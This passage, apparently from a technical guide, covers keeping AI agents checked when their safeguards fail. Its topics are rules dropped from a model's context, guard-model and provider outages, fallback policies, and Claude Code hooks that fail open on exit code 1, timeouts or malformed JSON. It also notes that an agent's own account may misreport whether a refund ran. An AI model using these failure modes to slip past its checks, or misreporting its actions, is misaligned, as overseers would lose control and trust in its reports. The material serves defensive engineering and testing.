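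Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from users. It also planned to add more switches for turning off a feature across the whole network, stop error reports from using up its machines' capacity, and review how each part of its traffic software fails. This work led to the fallback described earlier, which uses an older configuration. Such a fallback should always raise an alert, because otherwise a run of bad files could go unnoticed until the last good file is dangerously old.

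### Rules that disappear from the model's context

Companies also write rules into a model's context, the text the model reads before choosing an action. Context is limited, so in a long session the agent's software may drop or summarise earlier text, including the rules.

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, May 2026) describes three ways this can go wrong. The software can drop a rule. It can weaken one, for example by turning "delete artifacts only if verification Z succeeds" into "cleanup artifacts when appropriate". It can also keep a rule's wording but attach it to the wrong object, so that a ban on refunding one order applies to another.

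Santos-Grueiro tested this on recorded runs from two systems, AutoGen on customer-service tasks (1,672 model calls) and OpenHands on software repairs (324 actions). He placed a rule either in the protected system text or in an early message of the ordinary history. He then varied the pressure, which is the amount of other text divided by the space available for it. Above 1, the text no longer fits.

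The table shows how often the rule survived.

| System and method of saving space | Where the rule was | Pressure 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, length limit | System text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, length limit | History | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keeps the start and end | History | 43% | 26% | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| AutoGen, limited message buffer | History | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
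| OpenHands, drops old text | System text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, drops old text | History | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summarises old text | History | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rule always survived when it was in the system text, but most methods eventually lost or weakened it when it was in the history. The only methods that always kept it intact there were ones that ignored the space limit.

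The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real use. In the original recordings, pressure never rose above 0.044 for AutoGen or 0.113 for OpenHands, so Santos-Grueiro had to create the shortage himself. The OpenHands data came from only five conversations, and he estimated text length by counting words instead of each model's tokens.

It also doesn't show that agents misbehave once a rule is gone. In a separate test of 90 runs with five models, the software lost or damaged the rule in 20 runs, but no model proposed a forbidden action in any of the 90. The tool descriptions still contained hints about the rule, which may have helped the models follow it. Twenty runs are also too few to rule out a problem. Even if models broke the missing rule 14% of the time, a test of 20 runs would have about a one-in-twenty chance of showing no violations.

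Santos-Grueiro also tested a common remedy for missing rules, which is to insert all applicable rules before each call to the model. In 25 of 48 test cases, the rules didn't all fit and the software continued with an incomplete set. When the software first checked whether the full set would fit, it stopped in those 25 cases and never continued with rules missing. This check was as effective at preventing silent omissions as the more elaborate design that Santos-Grueiro proposes.

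A guard model can lose rules in the same way. In Claude Code, a user can tell the agent "don't push", and the classifier will block attempts to upload code. But the classifier rereads the conversation for every check instead of storing the instruction as a rule. Anthropic warns that the instruction can disappear when the software shortens the conversation. The classifier may then return a well-formed "allow" for an action the user has forbidden. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

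The shop should therefore keep its $25 limit in the rule engine, which compares the amount with the limit regardless of what the model's context contains. Some rules, such as a ban on revealing one customer's details to another, need a language model to interpret them. The enforcement point should send the current text of those rules to the guard model with every request and record their version number. If the full text doesn't fit in the guard model's context, the enforcement point should record "no verdict" and hold the message.

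## Provider outages: when the supplier of a check is down

A company that rents its guard model from an outside supplier can't repair the model when it goes down, and the outage may last for hours.

The danger depends on whether the outage also stops the agent. If the agent's own model comes from the same supplier and fails too, the agent proposes nothing, so no unchecked action can run. Customers have to wait and staff have to suspend stolen accounts by hand, but the agent pays no bad refunds. The risk is greater when only the check is down, because the agent keeps proposing refunds and messages.

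### How long an agent works without its guard

Suppose the agent's model and the guard model each work 99.5% of the time and fail independently. A year has 8,760 hours, so the agent works without its guard for

0.995 × 0.005 × 8,760 ≈ 44 hours a year

Now suppose the shop adds a second guard that is equally reliable and also fails independently. The agent is exposed only when both guards are down:

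0.995 × 0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 ≈ 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes a year

The last 0.005 in this formula is the chance that the second guard is down when the first one is. It is that low only if the guards share nothing that can break. The table shows what happens if they share something that can.

| Chance that the second guard is down when the first is | Time without either guard |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent) | 13 minutes a year |
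| 10% | 4.4 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours |
| 100% | 44 hours |

An overlap of 10% makes the exposed time 20 times as long, so when the shop chooses a second guard, it should first check what the two guards share, such as a cloud company or a login service.

By contrast, the exposed time shrinks when outages of the agent's model and its guard overlap. If the model is also down for half of the guard's downtime, the exposed time falls from 44 hours to 22. A company could shorten the exposed time by renting the model and the guard from one supplier, but a single outage would then stop all the agent's work.

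Models from one supplier can also fail separately. According to Claude Code's error documentation, Anthropic tracks capacity for each model, so a surge in demand can overload the guard's model while the agent's model still works. In older versions of Claude Code, an expired login token could make every classifier request fail, and auto mode then denied every action that needed a check until the software renewed the token.

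### How suppliers fail together

An outage that began on 19 October 2025 disrupted the Northern Virginia region of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, for about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the software that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Two copies of this software interfered with each other and left the database's address record empty, so programs could not open new connections to it.

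Sign-in depended on the database too. For about an hour and a half, many customers couldn't log in to AWS's management console, and the service that issues temporary credentials returned errors. The credential service had problems again for 88 minutes the next morning. In every region, Redshift, a data analysis service, rejected queries from people using ordinary AWS logins, because a defect made it look up their user groups in Virginia.

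Machines that customers had already rented kept running throughout. An agent on one of them could have kept working while its checks couldn't get credentials and the staff who approve its requests couldn't log in.

AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account-lookup system if that system stopped giving successful responses. During the outage, the system kept responding, but its responses were invalid, so the bypass never started and the site locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours. Similarly, a shop that switches to a backup guard only after an error or a timeout won't switch if the main guard returns invalid responses.

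A supplier can fail because one of its own suppliers does. On 12 June 2025, the day Google's Service Control crashed, Cloudflare had an outage of 2 hours and 28 minutes. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, explain that many Cloudflare products read their settings from a storage service that relied partly on an outside cloud company. CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages* identifies the company as Google. Cloudflare had previously used two storage suppliers. According to its *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025), it had moved to one earlier that year, knowing this was riskier, while it built its own storage.

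A company that used Google for its guard and Cloudflare for its staff logins could have lost both that day, even though they came from separate suppliers. All logins that depended on a person's identity failed at Access, Cloudflare's login service. An emergency switch for disconnecting Cloudflare's software on staff devices also stopped working because it used the same storage.

The company that supplies the agent's model can have these problems too. OpenAI (2026) reported higher error rates for 6 hours and 42 minutes on 23 July. An infrastructure provider's routine maintenance had spread to more network devices than planned and removed routes that carried OpenAI's traffic. The errors affected ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex, the API and image moderation requests. A shop that used OpenAI for both its agent and its guard might have lost either or both.

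Two days later, a faulty configuration update disrupted an OpenAI service that handles logins and other tasks. According to OpenAI's incident report (2026), all the main products had errors for about 85 minutes in total.

A checking service can also fail while the agent's model keeps working. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) records about 36 hours of raised error rates on 1 and 2 November in a service that screens text and images for harmful content. The notice lists no other service, so agents on OpenAI's models probably kept working. Some checks still got answers during this partial outage, but it lasted almost as long as the 44 hours a year calculated above.

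The shop shouldn't wait for a status page to learn which case it is in. On 2 March 2026, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026) reported at 12:21 UTC that login was failing but the interface for other companies' programs was working. At 13:37 it added that some functions of that interface were failing too. The shop's own record of failed checks would show such failures sooner, provided the shop doesn't keep that record with the same supplier. According to the report that Ventrata reposted, some of Google's customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it too in the June 2025 outage.

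### Another model, local rules or a queue

When the guard model's supplier goes down, messages and refunds need a fallback, but the shop's lookups and account suspensions can continue as usual because only the rule engine checks them.

A guard model from another supplier is the closest replacement. Once a circuit breaker has opened on the usual guard, the enforcement point can send requests straight to the backup. But the backup will make different mistakes, and its scores may not mean the same thing. Suppose the usual guard gives each refund request a risk score from 0 to 1, and the shop refuses those above 0.8. The backup might give 0.6 to a fraudulent request that the usual guard would score above 0.8, so the request would pass under the old threshold. The shop needs to run both guards on the same saved requests before an outage and choose a separate threshold for the backup.

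A cruder guard is sometimes at least as safe as a more refined one. Anthropic measured the fast first pass of Claude Code's classifier both alone and combined with the slower second pass.

| Classifier | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Real oversteps missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic tuned the first pass to lean toward blocking. If only the second pass went down and a company blocked every action the first pass flagged, it would miss fewer dangerous actions but block about 850 of every 10,000 harmless ones instead of 40. That would be tolerable for a few hours if the blocked actions could wait.

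A third option is to let the agent's own model do the checking. That model is available almost whenever the agent is working, so the agent would rarely run without a check. According to Anthropic, Claude Code usually has the session's own model review actions when the user's provider doesn't offer the default classifier model or the organisation has excluded it. If the classifier is only temporarily down, Claude Code denies the action instead. But a model reviewing its own action may repeat its error, and text that fooled it the first time may fool it again.

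Anthropic reduces that risk by removing tool results and the agent's explanations from what it sends the classifier, so a malicious web page that the agent has read never reaches the classifier directly. The shop can't copy this completely, because its guard has to read the customer's email to judge a refund.

Using another supplier also means sending it customers' data, so the shop needs a contract that permits this before an outage starts. The shop can remove names and addresses from refund requests, but not from outgoing messages, because the guard needs the address to detect that it belongs to someone else.

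A large outage may also send many companies to the same few alternatives, so the backup could be slow or overloaded just when the shop needs it.

Local rules avoid both problems because they run on the shop's own machines, but they catch much less. Without its language model, Son's gateway caught only a third as many dangerous calls. Rules work best when the danger is visible in a number or a fixed field, such as a refund amount, and they can't detect whether a paragraph reveals something private.

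During the outage, the shop can limit the agent's messages to a few fixed templates, such as "Your order {number} has left our warehouse", and have the enforcement point fill in the details from the order record. The messages then contain no free text for a guard model to check.

A queue needs no second guard and sends no data anywhere, but it causes more problems the longer the outage lasts. If the shop holds 40 small refunds an hour, about 100 will be waiting after an outage as long as Cloudflare's in June 2025, and 1,440 after 36 hours. With 100 refunds waiting, the customers would probably accept an apology. With 1,440, some customers would ask their banks to reverse the original payments, and staff would have to sort out which refunds were still due.

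### A person in place of the guard

Asking a staff member to judge the waiting calls may be less safe than it seems. The best evidence is the August 2026 study described earlier, in which Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands that its classifier blocked.

Anthropic hired the testers through a research company. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They worked in a test environment, where approving the planted command ran nothing harmful. The table compares their decisions with the classifier's verdicts on the same commands.

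| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers were the only protection in their sessions, as a staff member would be when covering for a broken guard. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. And "clearly dangerous" commands are probably easier for a classifier to judge than real cases, where the question is often whether the user gave permission. The 17% miss rate on real oversteps, shown above, is consistent with this.

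These points weaken the 89% more than the 13.6%. If people approve most commands that are clearly dangerous, they are unlikely to do better with subtle ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, so its argument is against routine clicking, not careful review.

Keeping the queue short won't fix the problem by itself, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The shop should also change the review itself, for example by telling the reviewer that the guard is down, showing the customer's refund history beside the request, and requiring the reviewer to type a reason before approving. These changes should help, but Anthropic's study didn't test them.

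With these fallbacks, the shop's plan for an outage at the guard model's supplier could look like this:

| Action | Fallback | If the fallback fails too |
|---|---|---|
| Message a customer | Fixed templates | Hold |
| Refund $40 | Backup guard, with its own threshold | Pay up to the outage limit, or hold if there are signs of an attack |
| Refund $4,000 | Backup guard, then a staff member as usual | Hold until a guard has judged it |

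### When the audit log is down

Many companies also rent their audit log. If it breaks, staff may never discover that a refund was wrong. An attacker may try to break the log on purpose, for instance by making the agent write so many entries that the log fills up, and then send a fraudulent request.

AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide* describes how an authorisation gateway for agents responds when it can't record events or decisions. The gateway sends security events to a stream that feeds its alerts, and it records each decision in a database. If the event stream is full, the gateway denies any action that is high-risk or changes something, but still evaluates low-risk reads as usual. If it can't write a decision to the database, it denies the call, even if the call is a low-risk read. The affected copy of the gateway then reports itself as unhealthy so that new requests go to other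 copies.

The split between risky actions and reads is therefore narrow, since a read can run without an alert but still needs a database entry. The entry matters because a read leaves no other trace. If the shop's agent pays a refund while the log is down, the payment system still has a record of the payment, and only the verdict and the reason are missing. If the agent looks up a customer's address for a stalker, the audit log may be the only evidence. AegisAgent also limits how many requests a customer can send, partly to keep a runaway agent from flooding the log.

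Hartman and Desai report that during Cloudflare's June 2025 outage, by contrast, active remote sessions continued without saving their command logs. Engineers use these sessions to type commands on a company's machines. Cutting them off might have interrupted urgent repairs, but customers who needed a complete record of the commands now have a gap in it.

The shop can usually avoid this choice by writing each entry to the enforcement point's own disk first and sending it to the log supplier later. If the agent makes 100,000 calls a day and each call produces two entries of two kilobytes, the shop writes about 400 megabytes a day, so ten gigabytes of disk would last 25 days. The local copy needs protection, because someone who controls the machine could delete or alter it. Storing a fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one makes most alterations easy to detect.

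If the local disk fails too, refunds, messages and any lookup that shows an address should wait. A suspension should still run, since it protects the customer and is recorded in the account itself.

### Restarting after an outage

The original fault in the AWS outage lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes, until engineers restored the database's address records. Full recovery took almost 12 hours more.

Clearing backlogs took much of that time. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one, and many leases had run out while the database was unreachable. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the renewals timed out before they finished, which created more work. Engineers had no written procedure for this. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which cleared the queues. They later removed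 the limits in stages over about two and a half hours.

Cloudflare had a similar relapse in November 2025. After engineers had sent out the corrected file, a backlog of login attempts and retries overwhelmed the customer dashboard for about 50 minutes, according to Prince. After the June outage, Cloudflare began building tools to restore services in steps.

The same thing could happen in the shop. Suppose the guard model can judge 60 calls a minute and normally receives 40, and 1,200 held calls are waiting when it recovers. If the enforcement point sends them all at once, a new call waits 20 minutes behind them. With a five-second deadline, nearly every call times out, and the guard appears to be down again. If the enforcement point sends new calls first and adds 20 held calls a minute, it clears the backlog in an hour. It would be safer to start with five a minute and increase the rate while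 response times stay normal.

Customers waiting in a chat should come before calls that have already waited for hours. AWS made a similar choice when it delayed background work to let requests needing an immediate response go ahead.

A service can fail again after it first recovers, so the first sign of recovery isn't a good reason to release the whole backlog. In OpenAI's outage of 23 July, an infrastructure provider's automatic defence against traffic floods began dropping legitimate traffic after the first recovery. On 25 July, an automated system reinstalled the faulty configuration about an hour and a half after engineers had removed it. The shop could wait until the guard has responded normally for 15 minutes before starting on the backlog.

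Held calls still need a fresh check just before they run, as they do after a timeout or a partition. The AWS outage began with a check that had gone out of date. One copy of the address software confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into long delays. By the time it applied the plan, another copy had installed a newer one. The old plan overwrote the newer one, and a clean-up process then deleted the old plan, leaving the record empty.

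Calls that ran unchecked during the outage should also be checked afterwards. After its November outage, Cloudflare reviewed and corrected all the emails that its filter had failed to move automatically. Once the backlog is clear, the shop can run the $40 refunds it paid without a verdict through the guard. If the guard rejects nine out of 100 when it normally rejects one, somebody probably took advantage of the outage. Staff should then investigate the accounts that received those nine refunds, and the shop should lower its limit for the next outage.

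## Writing down and testing what happens when checks fail

A failure rule only works if the enforcement point can read it while the check is down. The shop should therefore keep its rules in a configuration file on the enforcement point's own machine. The decision service is a poor place for them because it may be the part that has stopped. One entry could look like this:

```yaml
- tool: refund
  amount: up to $100
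  failed_check: guard_model
  failure: timeout
  retry_for: 8 seconds
  then: run
  cap: $1,000 a day
  signs_of_attack: hold for 1 day
```

The enforcement point reads the tool and amount from the call itself. The next two lines identify the failure, and the rest give the response, its time limit and the most the shop can pay out. The enforcement point should not load an entry with no time limit, because a call could then wait forever. It should also reject an uncapped "run" for any tool that moves money.

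### The shop's failure rules

The responses below follow from the cost rule. In the timeout and malformed-output columns, the failed check is the guard model for messages and refunds, and the rule engine for lookups and suspensions. In the partition, the gateway can't reach the rule engine but can still reach the tools. The provider outage makes the rented guard model unavailable.

| Action | Timeout | Network partition | Malformed output | Stale policy | Provider outage |
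|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Retry for 200 ms, then run without the address | Use saved rules for 4 minutes, then run without the address | Retry for 200 ms, then run without the address | Accept an "allow" for 4 minutes, then run without the address | Check as usual, within 200 ms |
| Message a customer | Retry for 10 seconds, then hold for 1 hour | Send fixed templates, hold the rest for 1 hour | Retry once within 10 seconds, then hold for 1 hour | Fetch the rules again for 10 seconds, then hold for 1 hour | Send fixed templates, hold the rest for 1 hour |
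| Refund $40 | Retry for 8 seconds, then pay within the cap | Use saved rules for 10 minutes or five refunds, then hold for 1 day | Retry once within 8 seconds, then hold for 1 day | Accept an "allow" for 10 minutes, then hold for 1 day | Try the backup guard for 8 seconds, then pay within the cap |
| Refund $4,000 | Retry and ask staff, for 8 working hours | Hold for 8 working hours | Backup guard, then staff, within 8 working hours | Hold for a fresh verdict, up to 8 working hours | Backup guard, then staff, within 8 working hours |
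| Suspend a stolen account | Retry for 200 ms, then suspend for 24 hours | Suspend for 24 hours | Retry for 200 ms, then suspend for 24 hours | Recheck an old "deny" for 200 ms, then suspend for 24 hours | Check as usual, within 200 ms |

The agent can make up to 100 unchecked lookups and 20 unchecked suspensions per outage. When the hold on a message or small refund runs out, a staff member decides what to do with it. When the hold on a large refund runs out, the refund expires unpaid and someone contacts the customer.

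The outage column treats lookups and suspensions as normal because the guard model never judges them.

The $40 refund goes ahead after a timeout but waits after a malformed reply, because the customer may have caused a single unreadable reply. If the customer's email is unusually long, the shop should hold the refund after a timeout too. If unreadable replies suddenly affect many customers, the enforcement point should use the outage column.

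During a network partition, the same refund eventually has to wait because the rule engine is unreachable. During a guard timeout, the rule engine still enforces the shop's current limits and accounts for any withdrawn permissions.

The strangest cell lets the agent suspend an account even though the last verdict was "deny". That verdict came from rules that may be out of date, and the suspension must still meet the conditions the shop set in advance.

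One failed call rarely shows which column applies, so the enforcement point should start with the timeout column and switch to another when many calls fail or the link is clearly down. The call's original clock must keep running after a switch, or each new diagnosis could restart the time limit.

### Unlisted actions, rule changes and double failures

Somebody will eventually give the agent a new tool and forget to write a failure rule for it. In that case, the default entry should hold the call for an hour, alert the tool's owner, and then refuse the call. The same default should apply when the check for a listed action fails in a way nobody anticipated.

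The agent must not be able to edit the file. Anyone on duty should be able to make a rule stricter immediately, because the worst result is some delayed work. Loosening a rule should require a second person's approval and an expiry date, so that a rule loosened during an outage doesn't stay loose.

Claude Code has some of these protections. Administrators can block most hooks (checks that users add themselves) except the organisation's own, which users can't switch off from their own settings. A hook can block most changes to the settings during a session. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic made the agent's file tools require permission before editing the local copy of an organisation's centrally managed settings.

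Sometimes two checks on one action fail together. A "deny" from any check that still works blocks the action, as with XACML's deny-overrides. Otherwise, an obvious rule is to apply the stricter of the responses to the two failures. *Anthropic's Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* describes a similar ordering for several hooks on one call, in which "deny" outranks "defer", then "ask", then "allow".

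When verdicts are missing, though, even the stricter response can be too loose. Suppose the guard model times out on a $40 refund while the gateway is cut off from the rule engine. One entry allows refunds within the cap and the other allows five refunds under saved rules, so applying the stricter one still lets five refunds through. But each entry was written for a case where the other check still works. The shop needs a separate rule that, when no live check remains, holds everything except suspensions and lookups without an address, which the shop has authorised in advance.

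### Claude Code's hooks

A hook is a program, web service or other handler that Claude Code calls at set moments. A `PreToolUse` hook runs before a tool call. If it is a command, it receives the details of the call, may print a decision in JSON, and returns a number called an exit code when it ends. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure, but Anthropic reserves 2 for blocking in these hooks.

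The table shows what happens to the tool call, according to the November 2026 documentation. A company can change the default for each hook by setting `onFailure` to "block".

| What the command hook does | Default | With `onFailure` set to "block" |
|---|---|---|
| Exits with 2 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Exits with 1 and prints no JSON | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Exits with 1 and prints a valid "allow" | Goes ahead | Blocked |
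| Can't start, for example because the script is missing | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Reaches its time limit | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Exits with 0 and prints invalid JSON | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Exits with 0 and prints plain text | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

"Goes ahead" means the call continues to Claude Code's other permission checks. A broken hook doesn't approve anything, so a deny rule that covers the same problem can still stop the call, and Claude Code may still prompt the user.

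The mistake in the second row is easy to make, because 1 is the usual code for failure on Unix systems. If a programmer ends a rule against deleting files with `exit 1`, the rule never blocks anything. The 600-second default time limit is also awkward, because a stalled hook can delay the agent for ten minutes and then let the call through unchecked.

The last row needs care even after a company has chosen "block". If a script prints "do not run this" but exits with 0, Claude Code treats the script as having succeeded without making a decision. The same thing happens if a script runs a check and then a second command, such as an upload of usage figures, because a script normally returns the exit code of its last command. Anthropic recommends ending the script with the check's exit code if the check fails.

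Anthropic added `onFailure` for command and web hooks on 8 October 2026. It doesn't apply to hooks that call an MCP tool or to hooks that run in the background, since the agent has already continued by the time background hooks finish. On 14 October, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it now refuses an action if a plugin's function hook can't receive the action or return a result. This change doesn't require a setting.

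Companies that build their own agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK can register a callback, a function in their own program, as a hook. If a `PreToolUse` callback times out, the SDK blocks the tool call and reports to the agent that the hook didn't respond. Older versions reported the timeout as a rejection by the user, which made unattended sessions stop and wait for someone. If the callback crashes, the SDK lets the action run by default. On 3 November, Anthropic added an option to block the action in that case too, but companies have to turn it on.

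The default can depend on what else is installed on the computer. On Windows machines without Git Bash, a program for running Unix-style commands, a failed command hook can block the tool call. Anthropic warns that a guard written for PowerShell, Windows' own command language, stops blocking on failure once somebody installs Git for Windows, unless `onFailure` is set. Because installing a version-control tool can unexpectedly weaken a security check, it is safer to set `onFailure` explicitly for every hook.

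### Hooks that failed silently

Mercer, in *Claude Code Hook Exit 127?*, describes a session in which eleven `PreToolUse` hooks missed 6,865 invocations. The path to the project's folder contained a space, and the hook commands didn't put the path in quotation marks, so the shell took the part before the space as the name of a program and couldn't find it. Each attempt ended with exit code 127, and the tool calls went ahead.

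The numbers shouldn't carry much weight. They are second-hand (the article attributes them to issue 81458 in Claude Code's public bug tracker), and Mercer is a pen name used by Aident, a company that sells tools for agents. The mechanism is sound, however, because Anthropic documents each step.

The case is worrying because the usual ways of looking for a fault would have missed it. A hook in this state still appears in Claude Code's list of hooks, and its script works when run by hand. Only the errors from the live session show that the hook never started. A company can avoid this fault by passing the path as a separate argument, which needs no quotation marks. `onFailure` would have turned the missed checks into refusals that somebody noticed.

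Similar reports exist for other coding agents. Vaughan writes in *Hook Gotchas* that OpenAI's Codex CLI also runs the tool when a hook exits with 1 or times out, and that teams often find out weeks later from their logs. *beforeShellExecution hook*, a bug report on the Cursor code editor's forum, describes a hook that tried to deny a command but printed invalid JSON, and Cursor ran the command. The denial quoted the command, so a quotation mark in the command probably broke the JSON. A forum reply called failing open the wrong default for security hooks.

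In *Race condition silently disables hooks that exit quickly*, another Cursor user reports that a very fast hook could print "deny" and finish before Cursor had read it, though only in some runs, when the agent made many calls at once. *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails* describes an invisible marker that Cursor put at the start of the hook's input on Windows, which broke the guards' parsers. The guards then allowed the commands, and an "on failure" setting can't prevent this because the check returns an approval instead of an error.

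### Fault injection

Fault injection means breaking a check on purpose and watching what happens to the action. It would have exposed most of these faults, which someone reading the configuration would have missed.

The shop should start with a test copy of its system, in which a stand-in for each tool records every request it receives and does nothing else. While all the checks work, staff confirm that a legitimate call goes through and that a forbidden one doesn't. Without this step, a blocked call might only show that the test itself is broken. They then inject one fault at a time:

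1. **Remove the check.** Stop the rule engine and send 150 lookups. The order system should receive exactly 100, none of which returns an address.
2. **Delay it.** Make the guard model deny a message after 12 seconds, two seconds past the limit. The message should still be on hold, and the late denial should cancel it.
3. **Cut its network.** Block the link to the rule engine, leave the payment system reachable, and request six $40 refunds within ten minutes. The payment system should receive five. When the link returns, the sixth needs a fresh verdict.
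4. **Corrupt its reply.** Take a fraudulent refund that the guard model normally denies, and replace the denial with half a JSON object, then an empty reply, an unknown label, and an approval that belongs to another call. The payment system should receive nothing.
5. **Age its rules.** Lower the refund limit from $100 to $25, but stop the update from reaching the rule engine. After 11 minutes, request $40. The refund should wait.

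Staff should cut the network in two ways, because they produce different failures. If the firewall rejects the connection, the gateway gets an error at once. If the firewall silently drops the data, the gateway has to wait until its deadline, which may run different code.

A forbidden call is a better test of whether a check fails closed than a legitimate one. If a legitimate call runs during a fault, the check may have failed open, or it may still be working through a route the tester forgot about. A working check would block a forbidden call, so if one runs, the check has failed open.

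Test results have to be measured at the tool, because the agent's own account may be wrong. It may report a refund that never happened, or say that one failed when it went through. The check's log isn't enough either, because a program can ignore a correct denial, as Skyvern did. In the shop, the test should count how many refund requests reached the payment system.

Anthropic describes a small version of the first test. A user registers a hook that points to a missing script, sets `onFailure` to "block", and asks Claude to run `ls`, a harmless command that lists files. Claude Code should block the command with an error that names the setting. Without the setting, `ls` runs. Anyone who relies on a hook can run this test in a few minutes.

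Liu and colleagues published a larger example, an experiment in which they cut one relay off from its gateways. It tests that one kind of fault thoroughly but doesn't cover slow checks or unreadable replies.

Some faults appear only occasionally, like the lost denials in Cursor, so testing a handful of calls isn't enough. If the shop sends 300 forbidden calls at once and none runs, it can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Running this test against a stand-in payment system costs almost nothing.

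The shop should also make two checks fail at the same time, let a hold reach its deadline, and repeat all the tests after every software update. On 8 October, for instance, Anthropic fixed a fault that made some hooks that use a language model allow actions they were instructed to block, so a test run in September wouldn't show how the October version behaves.

### What to measure

The first measure is the number of actions that ran without a verdict. The shop can find them by matching the tool's records against the log of verdicts. It should then subtract those that a failure rule permitted, such as the 100 lookups, which should leave zero. Even a small excess, such as 103 lookups reaching the order system instead of 100, may mean that several gateways are each keeping their own count.

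The second is the number of legitimate actions that the system refused or held past their time limit. To measure it, the shop needs to replay a saved set of real requests that it knows to be good during each fault. A test with only forbidden calls would give a perfect score to an agent that refuses everything. The shop should list the results by action and weight them by how much harm refusing each one would do.

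The third is the time from the start of the fault until a person knows about it. At 20 calls a minute, a failure that nobody notices for eight hours lets 9,600 unchecked calls through. The measurement should end when a person reads the alert, because a log entry may go unread. Anthropic advises users to watch for an error notice the first time a new policy hook runs, which works for a developer at a terminal but not for an agent working overnight. Until November, Claude Code showed nothing in the main view when auto mode's check gave no answer for a subagent's call. Anthropic has since added a notice.

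The shop can shorten this time by testing continuously. Every five minutes, it could send the live enforcement point a refund request that the rules forbid, using a test account and a payment record that can't move real money. A denial shows that the rule engine is responding and that the enforcement point is applying its verdicts. If the request reaches the payment system or comes back with no verdict, the test should alert the person on duty. The alert would then go out within about five minutes of a silent failure, at any hour.
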